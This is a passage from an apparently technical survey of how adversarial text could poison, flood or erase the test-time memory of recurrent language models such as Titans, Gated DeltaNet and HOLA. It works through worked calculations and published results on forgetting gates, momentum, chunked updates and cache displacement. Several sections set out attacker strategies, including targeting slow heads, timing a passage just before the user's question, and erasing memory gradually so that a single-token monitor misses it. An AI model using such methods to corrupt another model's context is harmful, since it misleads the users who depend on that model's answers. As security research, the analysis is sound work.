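Repeated filler had the opposite effect. On the test where Gated DeltaNet scored almost 100% at every length, KronLSTM scored 66.2% at 4,000 tokens, 29.4% at 8,000 and 11.6% at 16,000. Hartl and colleagues attribute this to errors that build up when the same keys recur, and regard the test as unrealistic for ordinary text. But an attacker isn't limited to ordinary text, and repeating a few sentences is one of the easiest attacks to try. The benchmark wasn't designed as an attack, so deliberately chosen sentences might do more damage.

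### Changing where writes go

Li, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Gated Slot Attention-2*, split the memory into two matrices. The first links keys to intermediate slots, and the second links the slots to values. Each matrix has its own error correction, so the model can revise both sides of an association. They report clear gains on long-context benchmarks. The design could make the memory more or less secure. An attacker could corrupt a stored value or change which slots a question activates.

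*Sparse Delta Memory* (2026) uses a larger memory and lets each write change only a limited number of selected slots. Text that doesn't select the slots holding the victim's fact would leave that fact unchanged, which should make indiscriminate flooding less efficient. A targeted attack would have to select those slots, and an attacker with the model's weights could search for text that does.

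## Forgetting gates: removing poison and erasing good content

A forgetting gate shrinks the whole memory at once, whatever keys the new text uses. At each token, Titans multiplies the old memory by 1 − α and then adds the new write. Content written at token i therefore reaches token t multiplied by

(1 − αᵢ₊₁)(1 − αᵢ₊₂) … (1 − αₜ).

If the forgetting rate α is constant, a fraction (1 − α)ⁿ of a write remains after n tokens. Half of the write is gone after ln 2 / −ln(1 − α) tokens, which is about 69 for α = 0.01 and 693 for α = 0.001.

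These half-lives assume that no later write changes what is stored under the same key. Delta-rule writes remove more of the old content, so the gate sets an upper limit on what survives. The half-lives also assume a matrix memory. In a two-layer network, the gate shrinks both matrices. With an activation function such as ReLU, which scales in proportion to its input, the output is multiplied by (1 − α)² per token, and the half-life at α = 0.01 is about 34 tokens.

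Uniform fading shrinks every answer from a matrix memory by the same factor, so it doesn't by itself make the answers wrong. Some models rescale the answer before using it, which cancels the shrinkage. But newer writes arrive at full strength, so fading gives them more weight relative to older ones. Suppose a text states an account number once and a false number 69 tokens later, and the step sizes are small. The two have nearly equal weight without forgetting, but with α = 0.01 the false one has about twice the weight of the true one.

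### Half-lives in trained models

*FlashQLA* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured the gates in two Qwen3.8 models on texts of 32,000 tokens, counting how many tokens the gates alone took to reduce old content to e⁻¹⁰ (about 1/22,000) of its size. This took fewer than 8,000 tokens in 66.9% of heads in the 27-billion-parameter model and 80.7% in the 2.4-trillion-parameter model. If the decay rate is constant, old content in those heads has a half-life of about 570 tokens or less. The remaining heads could hold a hostile write for much longer.

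In *A Single-Layer Model Can Do Language Modeling*, Wang (2026) found a similar split in a model with 130 million parameters and 15 memory heads. Six heads faded to 37% of their content in one to three tokens, while the other nine took 5 to 322 tokens. The heads have identical designs, so the difference came from training. Wang did not test whether the model uses the slow heads for long-range prediction.

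An attacker who wants a write to last should therefore aim at the slow heads. The write's key also matters, because later delta-rule writes erode some directions within a head faster than others. *SpectralShift* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) rescaled the gate weights of an attention-free Gated DeltaNet model, which increased the number of directions that survived about 6,500 tokens from 1,036 to 1,308. The average retrieval score rose from 8.6% to 32.9%. The hidden facts' keys also overlapped more with the surviving directions, so the extra directions may not explain the whole gain. Any such change would also preserve hostile writes.

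### Poison fades, and so does everything else

Forgetting limits how much damage a flood can do. In an additive memory with 128-dimensional random keys and values of length 1, 10,000 unrelated writes without forgetting add noise about 8.8 times as long as a freshly stored value. With α = 0.01, the noise levels off at about 0.6 times the length of a freshly stored value, however long the flood is.

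The forgetting gate also fades facts that an attacker wants to evict, so the attacker can remove them just by making the input longer. With α = 0.001, 5,000 tokens of harmless filler leave 0.7% of an old write. Overwriting is much slower when steps are small. With a step size of θ = 0.01, random delta-rule writes need almost 9,000 tokens to halve an old value, while this gate needs 693.

An attacker also benefits when their passage comes late in the text. Its tokens set the forgetting rates for everything before it, including the user's instructions, while the poison fades only at rates set by the text that follows. If the user asks a question immediately afterwards, the poison has hardly faded.

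Forgetting also gives little protection against a repeated hostile input. An additive write repeated once per half-life never falls below half its original size, and after four repetitions it stays above 90%. *BadViM* (2025) exploits this in Vision Mamba, a recurrent image model. The forgetting gate soon weakens a trigger confined to one patch of the image, so the attack spreads the trigger over the image and the model receives it again at every step. The BadViM attacker also controls the model's training, unlike someone who writes a web page. Operators can also use repetition to preserve an important instruction, by repeating it every few hundred tokens.

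### Input that opens the gate

An attacker may not need thousands of tokens, because the model computes α from its input. In the form that Hatamizadeh and colleagues give for Gated DeltaNet, the fraction erased is

α = 1 − exp(−c · softplus(w · x + b)),

where x is the token's vector, w, b and c are learned, and softplus(z) = ln(1 + eᶻ). If c = 1, this simplifies to the sigmoid of w · x + b. A score of −6.9 erases 0.1% of the memory, and a score of 2.2 erases 90%. Softplus has no upper limit, so the formula allows almost complete erasure. Whether real text can produce such a score depends on the trained weights. With a copy of the model, an attacker could calculate the first layer's score for every token in the vocabulary.

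An attack can also erase the memory gradually, over many tokens with moderately high α. If a passage raises α from 0.001 to 0.05 for 100 tokens, only 0.6% of the earlier content remains, compared with 90% at the normal rate. A monitor that looks for single tokens with α near 1 would miss this.

Trained gates sometimes erase almost all of a slot's content. *Sparse Delta Memory* reports that the gate in a 1.4-billion-parameter model keeps about 95% of what is in a slot on average during training, but its lowest values are close to zero. The gate acts only on selected slots, so this result doesn't show that ordinary text would clear a whole matrix. It does suggest that capping α could interfere with behavior the model has learned.

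Behrouz and colleagues include a forgetting gate, α, so that the memory can drop information it no longer needs, and they note that α near 1 clears the entire memory. Clearing is useful when a new document begins, so text that imitates the start of one might also trigger it. This is a conjecture, but researchers could check it by recording α around ordinary document boundaries. Mamba's forgetting also depends on the input, and Bonetto describes how hostile text can trigger it and collapse the memory.

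When a token causes the gate to clear the memory completely, the memory then contains only that token's update. In the parcel example, the memory returns (5, 10) before the clearing, the new value is (5, 0), and θ = 0.5. If α = 1 and there is no momentum, Gated DeltaNet returns (2.5, 0), half of the new value. Titans returns (0, −5), which resembles neither the old value nor the new one, because it computes the error from the old memory before discarding that memory.

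A network memory could also recover from clearing more slowly than a single-matrix memory. In the two-layer equations, the write to each matrix contains a factor that depends on the other matrix. If clearing shrinks both matrices to 1% of their size, later writes for the same error also shrink to roughly 1%, so benign text refills the memory slowly. Writes to a single-matrix memory stay at full size even after it is emptied. Nobody appears to have tested for this slowdown in Titans, and a residual connection or normalisation inside the memory could prevent it.

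### One gate or one per channel

Gated DeltaNet has one forgetting rate per head, so a token that triggers forgetting weakens every association in that head equally. Kimi Delta Attention has a separate rate αᵢ for each key dimension, or channel. Cerruti and colleagues explain that it can preserve some dimensions while forgetting others, and that it behaves like Gated DeltaNet if all the rates are equal. Zhang and colleagues say this finer gating uses the limited memory more effectively.

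For a value stored under a key of length 1, the share that survives one step is the sum of (1 − αᵢ)kᵢ² over the channels. If 90% of a key's squared length lies in 20 of 128 channels, a token that clears those 20 erases 90% of the value and can leave other facts almost untouched. An operator might not notice, because the model would otherwise behave normally. If keys are spread evenly over all the channels, clearing 20 removes about 16% of each value. Clearing the whole memory requires high forgetting rates in all 128 channels.

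Separate gates can also make stored facts interfere with each other. Suppose a memory holds v₁ under the key (0.6, 0.8) and v₂ under (0.8, −0.6). These keys are perpendicular, so querying with either key returns only its own value. If a token clears the first channel, the first key returns 0.64v₁ − 0.48v₂ and the second returns 0.36v₂ − 0.48v₁. The second answer now contains more of the wrong value than of the right one, even though the token wrote nothing. A single gate can't do this, because it shrinks both answers without mixing them.

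Which design is easier to attack therefore depends on how trained keys use the channels. Anyone with the released Kimi weights could measure that.

### Forgetting on ordinary text

Behrouz and colleagues tested the value of forgetting by changing one part of the Titans memory at a time. The long-context test is BABILong.

| Version | Perplexity | Reasoning accuracy | Long-context accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
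| Base memory, without attention | 27.01 | 47.83% | 92.68% |
| Linear memory | 28.49 | 46.97% | 85.34% |
| No convolution | 28.73 | 45.82% | 90.28% |
| No momentum | 28.98 | 45.49% | 87.12% |
| No forgetting | 29.04 | 45.11% | 85.60% |
| No fixed learned vectors | 27.63 | 46.35% | 92.49% |
| Base with attention, MAC | 26.67 | 48.65% | 97.95% |
| Base with attention, MAG | 25.70 | 48.60% | 96.70% |
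| Base with attention, MAL | 25.91 | 47.87% | 96.91% |

Removing the forgetting gate lowered long-context accuracy by 7 points and raised perplexity more than any other change. All the text was benign, so the table doesn't show whether forgetting makes the memory safer. It also compares a model with a gate to one without, whereas an attacker would make an existing gate open at the wrong time.

The shuffling experiment in *Rethinking Expressivity and Efficiency in Test-Time Training* comes closer, and mistimed forgetting did little harm in it. But shuffling doesn't change the overall amount of forgetting, while an attacker would increase it.

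### Models that never learn to forget

A model can have a forgetting gate and hardly use it. In *Stuffed Mamba*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied Mamba-2, which has a gate but writes additively. All but the smallest model found a passkey almost perfectly within their training length of 8,000 tokens. Beyond 16,000 tokens, the models often failed, even when the passkey was very recent.

The models had kept too much, with some heads still retaining more than 99.7% of the first token's contribution after 8,000 tokens. At a constant rate, that implies a half-life of almost two million tokens, so a hostile write in such a head would last for practically any session. Length alone could also make the model lose track of recent facts. In a 370-million-parameter model, the contents of some heads changed sharply once a text of only newline characters passed the training length.

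Chen and colleagues blame training texts that are too short to fill the memory, which let the model reduce its loss without learning to forget. When they trained a model on 512-token sequences, early checkpoints could handle longer texts, but later ones lost this ability. The minimum training length at which forgetting appeared grew linearly with the size of the memory. Enlarging a memory to resist flooding could therefore prevent the model from learning to forget, unless developers also train it on longer texts.

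Even without retraining, more forgetting reduced the failure on long texts, but it made the model worse on short ones. Chen and colleagues tested this by multiplying the fraction kept at each token by 0.9999 and the size of new writes by 0.75. They did not study Titans or Gated DeltaNet. The short half-lives in most Qwen3.8 heads suggest that large delta-rule models learn to forget, though some of the slower heads could still keep too much.

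### Keeping a slower copy

*Integral DeltaNet* describes the loss of useful associations as a trade-off for reducing interference. In its three-key example, Gated DeltaNet can't avoid this loss with any choice of gates, because the first key is the sum of the other two. A matrix must therefore return the sum of the other two keys' answers for the first key. If both of those answers are "yes", the matrix also returns "yes" for the first key, although the right answer is "no".

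The proposed remedy is a second matrix X, which keeps a running average of the main memory:

X ← λM + (1 − λ)X

A learned gate then sets how much of each answer comes from M and how much from X. With λ = 1/8, X still favours "no" for the first key, by about 0.26 to 0.21, because it includes the memory from before the later writes. A model that reads the first answer from X and the other two from M answers all three correctly.

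*Integral DeltaNet* also compares models with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on texts of 4,000 tokens. The last column shows Kimi Delta Attention with the slower matrix added.

| Retrieval test | DeltaNet, no forgetting | Gated DeltaNet | Kimi Delta Attention | With slower matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number in repeated text, 8,000 tokens | 100.0% | 63.6% | 78.4% | 92.4% |
| Number in natural text, 4,000 tokens | 80.6% | 89.8% | 70.0% | 99.6% |
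| Number in natural text, 8,000 tokens | 47.6% | 28.0% | 32.8% | 49.2% |
| Hard-to-guess value, 2,000 tokens | 65.2% | 63.2% | 68.8% | 58.6% |
| One of several keys, 4,000 tokens | 30.4% | 25.0% | 20.8% | 35.6% |
| Average of six real-world tasks | 32.8% | 34.7% | 35.4% | 37.3% |

DeltaNet, which can forget only by overwriting, beat both gated models at 8,000 tokens and on the test with several keys. This complicates the Titans result, where removing forgetting hurt performance. Error correction already clears some old content, so a delta-rule model may need its gate less than Mamba-2 does, and may lose useful facts by using it. Adding the slower matrix helped on most tests, but it lowered Gated DeltaNet-2's accuracy on repeated text at 8,000 tokens from 97.8% to 85.8%.

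The slower matrix would partly back up the main memory against an attacker. If one token cleared M, X would keep a fraction 1 − λ of what it held. In the paper, λ starts training at about 1/1,024, which gives old content in X a half-life of about 710 tokens, though training can change λ. The backup would also preserve poison, even after clean text had corrected the main memory. It adds another target too, because the model computes λ from the input, and a token that pushed both α and λ close to 1 would clear both matrices.

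## Momentum and chunked updates

A forgetting rate of 0.01 halves a write in 69 tokens if the memory applies the write only once. Titans applies each write many times, because momentum adds a fraction η of the previous update at every token. It also computes the gradients for a whole chunk of tokens from the same starting memory, so the error doesn't shrink between copies of an input repeated within the chunk. Either feature can make a passage change the memory much more than the formula for a single write gives.

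Let w be the write that one token causes, which is −θ times its gradient. The rule S ← ηS + w adds w to the memory at that token, ηw at the next and η²w at the one after. If η is constant and nothing is forgotten, the total after n more tokens is

w(1 − ηⁿ⁺¹)/(1 − η),

which approaches w/(1 − η). For η = 0.9, the memory eventually receives ten times the original write, and just over half of that arrives within seven tokens.

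### Momentum repeats old writes

Behrouz and colleagues motivate momentum with human memory, where a surprising moment holds our attention long enough for us to remember the whole episode. But in a linear memory, the momentum S is only a sum of terms θeᵢkᵢᵀ from earlier tokens, each shrunk by the momentum factors since then. Every term contains an old key and an old error, so if a later token causes no error, momentum stores nothing about it. *Activation-Keyed Momentum* (2026), a paper on optimisers for ordinary training, similarly describes the momentum buffer as an associative memory of past key-value pairs.

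Momentum strengthens the memory of a shocking sentence, but an attacker can't rely on it to get the bland sentences that follow stored too. It can still affect later tokens indirectly, because repeating an old write changes what the memory returns for overlapping keys, and so changes the errors for those keys.

A hostile write also persists in the momentum S, because the forgetting gate shrinks only the memory M. Suppose the token right after the write clears M completely, with α = 1. S still contains the write and keeps adding it to M, so with η = 0.9, nine tenths of the write's eventual effect still reaches M. To remove the write, the model would also have to set η close to zero.

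### How a write grows before it fades

With a constant forgetting rate, the part of the write that momentum adds j tokens later has n − j tokens in which to fade by token n. Adding up these parts gives the write's size as a multiple of w:

Σ ηʲ(1 − α)ⁿ⁻ʲ = ((1 − α)ⁿ⁺¹ − ηⁿ⁺¹)/((1 − α) − η),

where j runs from 0 to n. The table uses η = 0.9 where there is momentum and α = 0.01 where there is forgetting.

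| Tokens after the write | Forgetting only | Momentum only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 6.9 | 6.5 |
| 24 | 0.79 | 9.3 | 7.8 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 10.0 | 4.0 |
| 300 | 0.05 | 10.0 | 0.5 |

With both, the write peaks at about 7.8 times its original size after roughly 24 tokens. It is back to its original size about 240 tokens after the write and down to half that size after about 310, compared with 69 without momentum. A larger η makes the write last even longer. If η and 1 − α are both 0.99, the formula becomes (n + 1) × 0.99ⁿ, which peaks at about 37.

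This timing suits an attacker whose passage comes just before the user's question, because the hostile write is still growing while the model processes the question.

### Later gradients can correct the overshoot or add to it

The derivation ignores the gradients of later tokens. If no later key overlaps with the hostile key, nothing corrects the write, and it overshoots whenever θ/(1 − η) is greater than 1. In the parcel example, the memory initially returns (5, 10) and the new value is (5, 0). With θ = 0.2, η = 0.9 and no forgetting, momentum applies twice the error in total, so the memory eventually returns (5, −10).

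If the same pair keeps arriving, later errors correct the overshoot, but with a delay. For θ = 0.1 and η = 0.9, 23% of the original error remains after four copies. The fifth copy takes the answer slightly past the target, and after nine the error is 60% of its original size in the opposite direction. The answer then swings around the target in smaller and smaller swings.

The attacker does more damage by stopping early. After five copies, the error is almost zero, but the momentum S is near its maximum. If the text then changes the subject, the leftover momentum keeps changing the answer until the error is 2.3 times its original size, in the opposite direction. Ordinary documents also mention something five times and move on, so outer-loop training favors gate settings that avoid this overshoot, but not for token combinations that occur only in hostile text.

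These swings caused trouble in Momentum DeltaNet, which adds momentum to a gated delta-rule model. *MDN* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) analyses the memory and its momentum as one system and shows that it can oscillate. Without limits on the gates, numerical failures could end training. The paper attributes these failures mainly to updates that flip sign, which can amplify the memory for a while even when the system is stable in the long run. To prevent the failures, the model caps the step size at the fraction the gate erases and keeps η between about 0.37 and 1. A separate learned factor, between 0 and 2, still scales each gradient.

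Because η has a lower limit, Momentum DeltaNet can never completely drop an earlier write's momentum. Titans applies θ once, to the new gradient, whereas Momentum DeltaNet's step size multiplies the whole momentum buffer. A later token with a large step size therefore also enlarges whatever earlier tokens left in the buffer, so an attacker could plant a write with one token and strengthen it with another.

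### What an attacker could do with a learned η

Titans computes η from each token. Behrouz and colleagues intend η to fall towards 0 when the context changes and rise towards 1 when a token is closely related to recent ones, and an attacker could exploit both behaviours.

Raising η prolongs a hostile write. If η is 0.99 for the next 50 tokens and then returns to 0.9, the write's total effect, ignoring forgetting, is about 46 times its initial size, compared with 10 times if η stays at 0.9. The attacker also supplies those 50 tokens, but their gradients last longer too, which may interfere with the attack. Lowering η can cut a legitimate write short. If the user's last token causes a write and the hostile passage then starts with η near zero, the write stays at a tenth of the size it would have reached. A write from ten tokens earlier would already have reached 69% of its full size, so this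 threatens only the most recent text.

Trained momentum factors vary a lot. *Rethinking Expressivity and Efficiency in Test-Time Training* measured the fraction of old momentum that survives a 512-token chunk in the 1.3-billion-parameter E²-TTT. On Wikipedia text, this fraction was 129 times larger at the 95th percentile than at the 5th. The design favours long persistence. A gate output of 0.5 gives η = 0.979, enough to multiply a write by about 47 without forgetting. But the maximum step size is only 0.01, so the paper bounds the total weight of one token's gradient at the end of a chunk at 5.12 (0.01 × 512).

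### When momentum reduces exposure

Momentum weakens an attack whose gradients keep changing direction. If successive writes alternate between w and −w, the size of the combined update settles at 1/(1 + η) times that of a single write, or about half for η = 0.9. With the same η, writes that all point the same way build up to ten times a single write. An attack is therefore stronger if it pushes consistently towards one false answer.

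A model with momentum can also use a smaller step size. With η = 0.9, θ = 0.01 eventually applies as much of each gradient as θ = 0.1 does without momentum. A hostile token then has a tenth of the immediate effect, and a later token with a low η can stop the rest. The tenfold multiplier therefore doesn't make a model ten times as vulnerable. In a smaller E²-TTT model, raising the maximum step size from 0.01 to 0.1 increased perplexity from 25.5 to 28.8, which suggests that training with momentum favours small steps. Nobody appears to have compared hostile writes in models trained with and without momentum.

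Removing momentum as a defence would make the model perform worse. It lowered long-context accuracy in the Titans ablation, and removing both momentum and forgetting from the smaller E²-TTT model raised perplexity from 25.5 to 26.6. Huang and colleagues report that at 400 million parameters, Momentum DeltaNet averaged 26.8% on six retrieval tasks, versus 22.9% for Gated DeltaNet.

### Repetition inside a chunk

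Computing each token's gradient from the memory left by the previous token is slow, because the hardware can't process the tokens in parallel. Titans therefore computes every gradient in a chunk from the memory as it was at the start of the chunk.

This removes the limit on repetition. When the memory updates after every token, r copies of an input leave only (1 − θ)ʳ of the error. Inside one chunk, every copy finds the original error e. Together they write rθe, and the remaining error is

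(1 − rθ)e.

With a step size of θ = 0.2, processing 16 copies of an input one at a time reduces the error to 3% of its original size. Processing them in one chunk makes a correction 3.2 times as large as the error, which overshoots and leaves an error 2.2 times the original size in the opposite direction. This calculation assumes a key of length 1, summed gradients, equal step sizes, and no momentum or forgetting.

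| Step size | Copies | Error left, one at a time | Error left, one chunk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4 | 41% | 20% |
| 0.2 | 8 | 17% | −60% |
| 0.2 | 16 | 3% | −220% |
| 0.01 | 16 | 85% | 84% |
| 0.01 | 64 | 53% | 36% |
| 0.01 | 512 | 0.6% | −412% |

Once rθ exceeds 2, each chunk of copies increases the error. At θ = 0.2, five consecutive chunks of 16 copies multiply the error by about 52. An attacker can then produce large writes by repeating one input instead of varying it.

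The result depends on where the chunk boundaries fall. If the same 16 copies are split evenly between two chunks, 36% of the error remains. An attacker usually doesn't know where the boundaries are, but can add more copies. With 16-token chunks, any run of 31 copies contains at least one full chunk.

Step sizes in trained models may be too small for this attack. At the median step sizes Hu measured in TTT-Linear, 16 copies would together apply at most about 0.7 times the error. The attacker would need tokens with unusually large steps, or a model with longer chunks.

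Momentum makes the problem worse. Reducing the step size θ from 0.2 to 0.02 offsets a momentum coefficient of η = 0.9 in the long run, but 16 copies of an input in one chunk still produce a correction 1.7 times the size of the error by the end of the chunk. The momentum carried into later chunks raises this to 3.2 times, unless new gradients oppose it.

Chunking also weakens corrections. Suppose an empty memory receives a false value and then the true one under the same key, with θ = 1. Updating after every token leaves only the true value. If both arrive in the same chunk, both errors are computed against the empty memory, so each error equals the whole value and the memory returns the sum of the two values. Within a chunk, the delta rule behaves like the additive rule, so a correction in the same chunk as a false claim doesn't overwrite it.

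### Evidence that chunk updates can become unstable

Inputs don't have to be identical for this to happen. For a linear memory with squared error, a chunk multiplies the old memory by I − Σθᵢkᵢkᵢᵀ. Tang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Modular TTT*, point out that the update can be unstable if this matrix has an eigenvalue larger than 1 in absolute value, which means it stretches some direction. The largest eigenvalue of the sum is roughly 2.9θ for 64 random keys in 128 dimensions and 64θ for 64 identical keys. It is between these values for text whose keys share a direction.

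Tang and colleagues tested this indirectly by training models with 256-token chunks and different initial step sizes. At 410 million parameters, without forgetting, a squared-error memory reached a loss of 3.40 when step sizes started near 1 and 2.93 when they started near 0.001. For a dot-product memory, the losses were 2.96 and 2.93. This much smaller difference fits the explanation, because a linear memory with a dot-product loss doesn't feed its own error back into the next update.

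Although the initial step size is small, the formula allows θ to reach 2 for any token, so a model that is stable on ordinary text could be unstable on text chosen to produce large steps.

In a two-layer memory, a chunk also changes both matrices at once, so the change in their product includes a term that multiplies the two updates together. Doubling the number of copies in the chunk quadruples this term. Tang and colleagues also show that scaling one matrix up and the other down leaves the memory's answers unchanged but alters its later updates. An attacker might therefore be able to prepare a memory for a large write without visibly changing its answers, though this is a conjecture. In tests by Tang and colleagues, deeper memories performed worse than single-layer ones, and some with normalisation diverged. Behrouz and colleagues, however, reported that greater depth helped in Titans.

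### Not all chunked models have this weakness

Some models use chunks only to speed up the arithmetic. Huang and colleagues describe how Gated DeltaNet and Kimi Delta Attention process chunks in parallel but get the same result, apart from rounding, as updating after every token. Each copy of a repeated input then produces a smaller error than the one before, as the delta rule requires. Momentum DeltaNet extends this exact method to momentum. The delta-rule layers in Qwen3.5 and Kimi K3 therefore avoid the weakness that Titans, TTT layers and LaCT have because they use outdated gradients.

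An operator can't necessarily fix a Titans model by choosing smaller chunks after training. *TNT* (2025) tested a 550-million-parameter Titans model trained with chunks of 64 tokens. The model performed best with the same chunk size at inference, and smaller chunks made it worse even though their gradients were fresher.

### What the Titans reimplementation found

Di Nepi and colleagues conclude that chunking is the main reason their version of Titans sometimes performs worse than standard models. Their chunks, however, are segments of 32 to 128 tokens that limit which tokens attention can access, so the finding doesn't measure the harm from outdated gradients.

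On a film recommendation task, the full model scored 0.437 on a measure of how high the right film ranked, compared with 0.445 for the standard model BERT4Rec. With attention alone, the score fell to 0.342, so the memory made up most of the loss from segmentation. In predicting masked words in news articles, larger chunks gave better results but needed more computation. All versions were weak at this task, with accuracies between 5.2% and 5.6%, so the differences between them are weak evidence about how a capable language model would perform.

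The recommendation result suggests that short segments make a model depend more on its memory, so an attack on the memory could do more damage when segments are short. The same researchers also froze the rest of the model and trained only the memory's weights on new articles. Accuracy changed only in the fourth decimal place for 50 passes through the data, then slowly declined. They suggest that the frozen keys and values no longer suited the changing memory. The decline is only weak evidence that repeated updates can do harm, because the experiment didn't repeat one input within a chunk.

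### How newer designs keep large chunks stable

Large chunks use hardware more efficiently, so recent designs accept big updates and limit the damage they do. A LaCT chunk may contain thousands of tokens. Zhang and colleagues warn that repeatedly adding up gradients can make the weights explode. They rescale the weights after every chunk, and one version also orthogonalises the combined update.

A simpler option is to average a chunk's gradients instead of adding them. With θ = 0.2, 16 copies in a 64-token chunk would then apply only 5% of the error. But a fact that appears once in the chunk would get 0.3%, which may be too little to remember. In *Universal Test-Time Training*, Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026) average over the chunk in some of their image models. Their main language models, which use chunks of 4,096 tokens, add the gradients.

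LaCT also averages the momentum factors over the chunk, so a single token has little influence on how long earlier writes persist. This would limit an attacker's control, but it can harm recall. E²-TTT reports that training its model with chunk averages for momentum and forgetting reduced accuracy at finding a passkey in 2,000 tokens from 95.6% to 25.2%. LaCT's own update rule scored 99.8% in the same architecture at that length, but 0% at 16,000 tokens.

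E²-TTT keeps separate factors for each token and limits them in other ways. It ties forgetting to the step size, so larger updates also erase more. Because both gates are limited, one token can erase at most 0.1% of the memory, and 512 tokens can erase at most about 40%. An attacker therefore can't clear this memory with a single token, which the Titans equations would allow.

Other designs change what the update compares against. *ParaTTT* (2026) updates the hidden layers of a deep memory with a gated delta rule, which erases outdated writes instead of accumulating them. *Fast Spatial Memory with Elastic Test-Time Training* (2026) keeps anchor weights as a stable reference during large-chunk updates. These anchor weights would help against poisoning only if they were set before the hostile text arrives.

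These measures don't guarantee stability on long inputs. In the E²-TTT tests, which used harmless text, LaCT's loss rose sharply as soon as the text exceeded the training length of about 2,000 tokens. Cai and colleagues also tested on harmless text, but they trained a small LaCT model on 32,000 tokens, and its performance declined much more slowly. It outperformed a model with only local attention until about 85,000 tokens.

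Large chunks also delay an attack's effect. LaCT, E²-TTT and the models of Cai and colleagues answer every query in a chunk from the memory as it was at the start of that chunk. A hostile passage in the same chunk as the user's question can therefore affect the answer through attention but not through the memory, so an attacker would do better to place the passage in an earlier chunk.

Cai and colleagues propose a design in which all layers share one pool of small memories, and the model adds up every layer's gradients before updating the memories. One passage can then write to the same memory through several layers, whereas in most designs an attacker has to influence each layer's memory separately. A shallow layer can also read what a deep layer wrote during the previous chunk.

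A memory in this pool can change even when a chunk writes nothing to it, because momentum from earlier chunks still updates it. The language models also rescale each combined update to a roughly fixed size, which cancels the shrinkage by η. According to the equations, a hostile update could therefore repeat at almost full strength with each chunk until new text writes to the same memory.

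## Stores that keep or drop items by a surprise score

In the designs so far, every token changes a shared, compressed memory, and surprise affects only the size of the change. Some models add a second store that holds exact copies of selected tokens. A score, often a measure of surprise, determines which tokens the model keeps. Later writes can't blur these copies, so the store protects facts that might be overwritten in the compressed memory. But it has room for only a few tokens, and an attacker whose text scores highly can fill it.

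### HOLA keeps the 64 largest writes

HOLA (Hippocampal Linear Attention), which Cui published in July 2026, adds a small cache to every layer of a Gated DeltaNet model. The layer scores each token by the size of its write to the matrix memory, θ‖e‖, and the cache holds the keys and values of the 64 highest-scoring tokens so far. An attention step reads the cache together with the current block of up to 256 tokens, and a learned gate adds the result to the matrix's output.

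At 340 million parameters, HOLA lowered perplexity on Wikitext from 27.32 to 22.92. A version that cached the 64 most recent tokens reached 25.04, so about half the gain came from having an exact cache at all. The choice of tokens mattered more for distant facts. On the easiest needle test at 32,000 tokens, HOLA found the fact 58% of the time, compared with 24% for the recency cache and 14% for no cache. But when a 2,000-token text contained several facts to report, HOLA scored 18% and plain Gated DeltaNet scored 24%. Each of these models comes from a single training run.

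Much of the benefit depends on how the model reads the cache. If queries and keys both have length 1, their match scores are so close together that a perfectly matching key gets only about 3.5% of the attention weight among 64 entries. Cui rescales queries and keys only when the model reads the cache, which makes the weights much more selective. In a 46-million-parameter model, this lowered perplexity from 70.1 to 59.5. With selective weights, 64 irrelevant tokens from an attacker would take little attention from the right token while it was still in the cache. They would do harm mainly by pushing that token out.

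### Displacing the cache

A token keeps the score it gets on arrival, so the lowest score in a full cache can only rise. The cache drops a fact for good once 64 other tokens have scored higher. An attacker who produces 64 tokens that outscore everything before them therefore replaces a layer's whole persistent cache. For the rest of the sequence, a new fact gets in only if it scores higher than the lowest-scoring of the attacker's tokens. This attack, cache displacement, is an untested inference from the selection rule.

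Alternating between contradictory statements could fill the cache more effectively than copying one sentence 64 times, because the error shrinks with each copy. Suppose values have length 1, every token has θ = 0.5, and the same key receives v and −v in turn. Each write then scores about 0.67, as in the earlier calculation, while a new fact under an unused key scores 0.5. Most of these writes cancel out in the matrix, but each takes a separate place in the cache, so about 32 such pairs could fill it and keep new facts out. If the two values are perpendicular instead of opposite, the writes score only 0.47, just below the new fact's score.

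An attacker may need only one place in the cache, because the cache stores a false value in full, while the matrix stores only a small part of it when the step size θ is small. In the cache, θ affects only the token's rank. If the true and false values have the same key, they get equal weight and the cache returns their average. This also happens with an honest correction, because the cache keeps the old value beside the new one. But a direct contradiction can have up to twice the error of the original fact, so it may rank higher and stay after the cache drops the original.

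Ordinary text also competes for places in the cache. In a text of 32,000 tokens, 64 places hold only the 0.2% of tokens with the highest surprise scores. HOLA scored 98% at 8,000 tokens on the easiest needle test, where the filler is repeated sentences that soon stop causing large writes. It scored 35% when the filler was prose. Prose may already displace many facts from the cache, but that would explain only part of the drop, because the matrix also retains facts less well in prose.

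The attack has to work in many layers at once. The 340-million-parameter model has 24, each with its own cache and scores, and a passage that scores highly in one layer may not in another. Displacing items from the caches also leaves the matrix memory in place. If the model fell back on its matrix alone, recall at 32,000 tokens might drop from 58% towards the 14% of plain Gated DeltaNet. It could drop further, because a model that trains with a cache may learn to store less in its matrix. Cui saw signs of this when a fixed, very selective read made recall of distant facts collapse.

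A badly filled cache might be worse than none. When Cui ranked tokens by error alone, a 46-million-parameter model predicted the digits of a distant passkey with 22% accuracy, compared with 55% without a cache and 67% with the usual score. The text was harmless and the model weighted its cache entries nearly equally, so this is only weak evidence of what hostile tokens could do.

An older design makes high scores easier to predict. *B'MOJO* (Zancato, Seshadri and colleagues, 2024) combines a Mamba-like memory with a store of unpredictable tokens. The model predicts its memory's next output as a weighted average of recent outputs, and stores the token if the error exceeds the smallest error already in the store. An abrupt change of content should therefore score highly, even if the same content appeared much earlier in the text. But an attacker would gain little from displacing the stored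 tokens in ordinary language modelling, since adding the store to a 1.4-billion-parameter model changed the logarithm of perplexity only from 2.27 to 2.26. On one test of extracting facts from long text, it raised a 370-million-parameter model's score from 15.6% to 17.9%.

### SR-TTT and its correction

Swamynathan's SR-TTT compares each token with recent text instead of with the best scores so far. It stores a token if the memory's squared error on it exceeds a moving estimate of the 95th percentile. A second condition applies to the whole chunk. When the store reaches its fixed capacity, the model drops the entries with the lowest priority.

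The first version of the paper reported that this store raised exact recall of a hidden passkey by 23 percentage points. Swamynathan has since retracted that result. An indexing error gave the model each answer token before the model had to predict it. With the same error, a model reached 100% accuracy on texts that didn't contain the answer. The store also let tokens attend to later text, including the answer.

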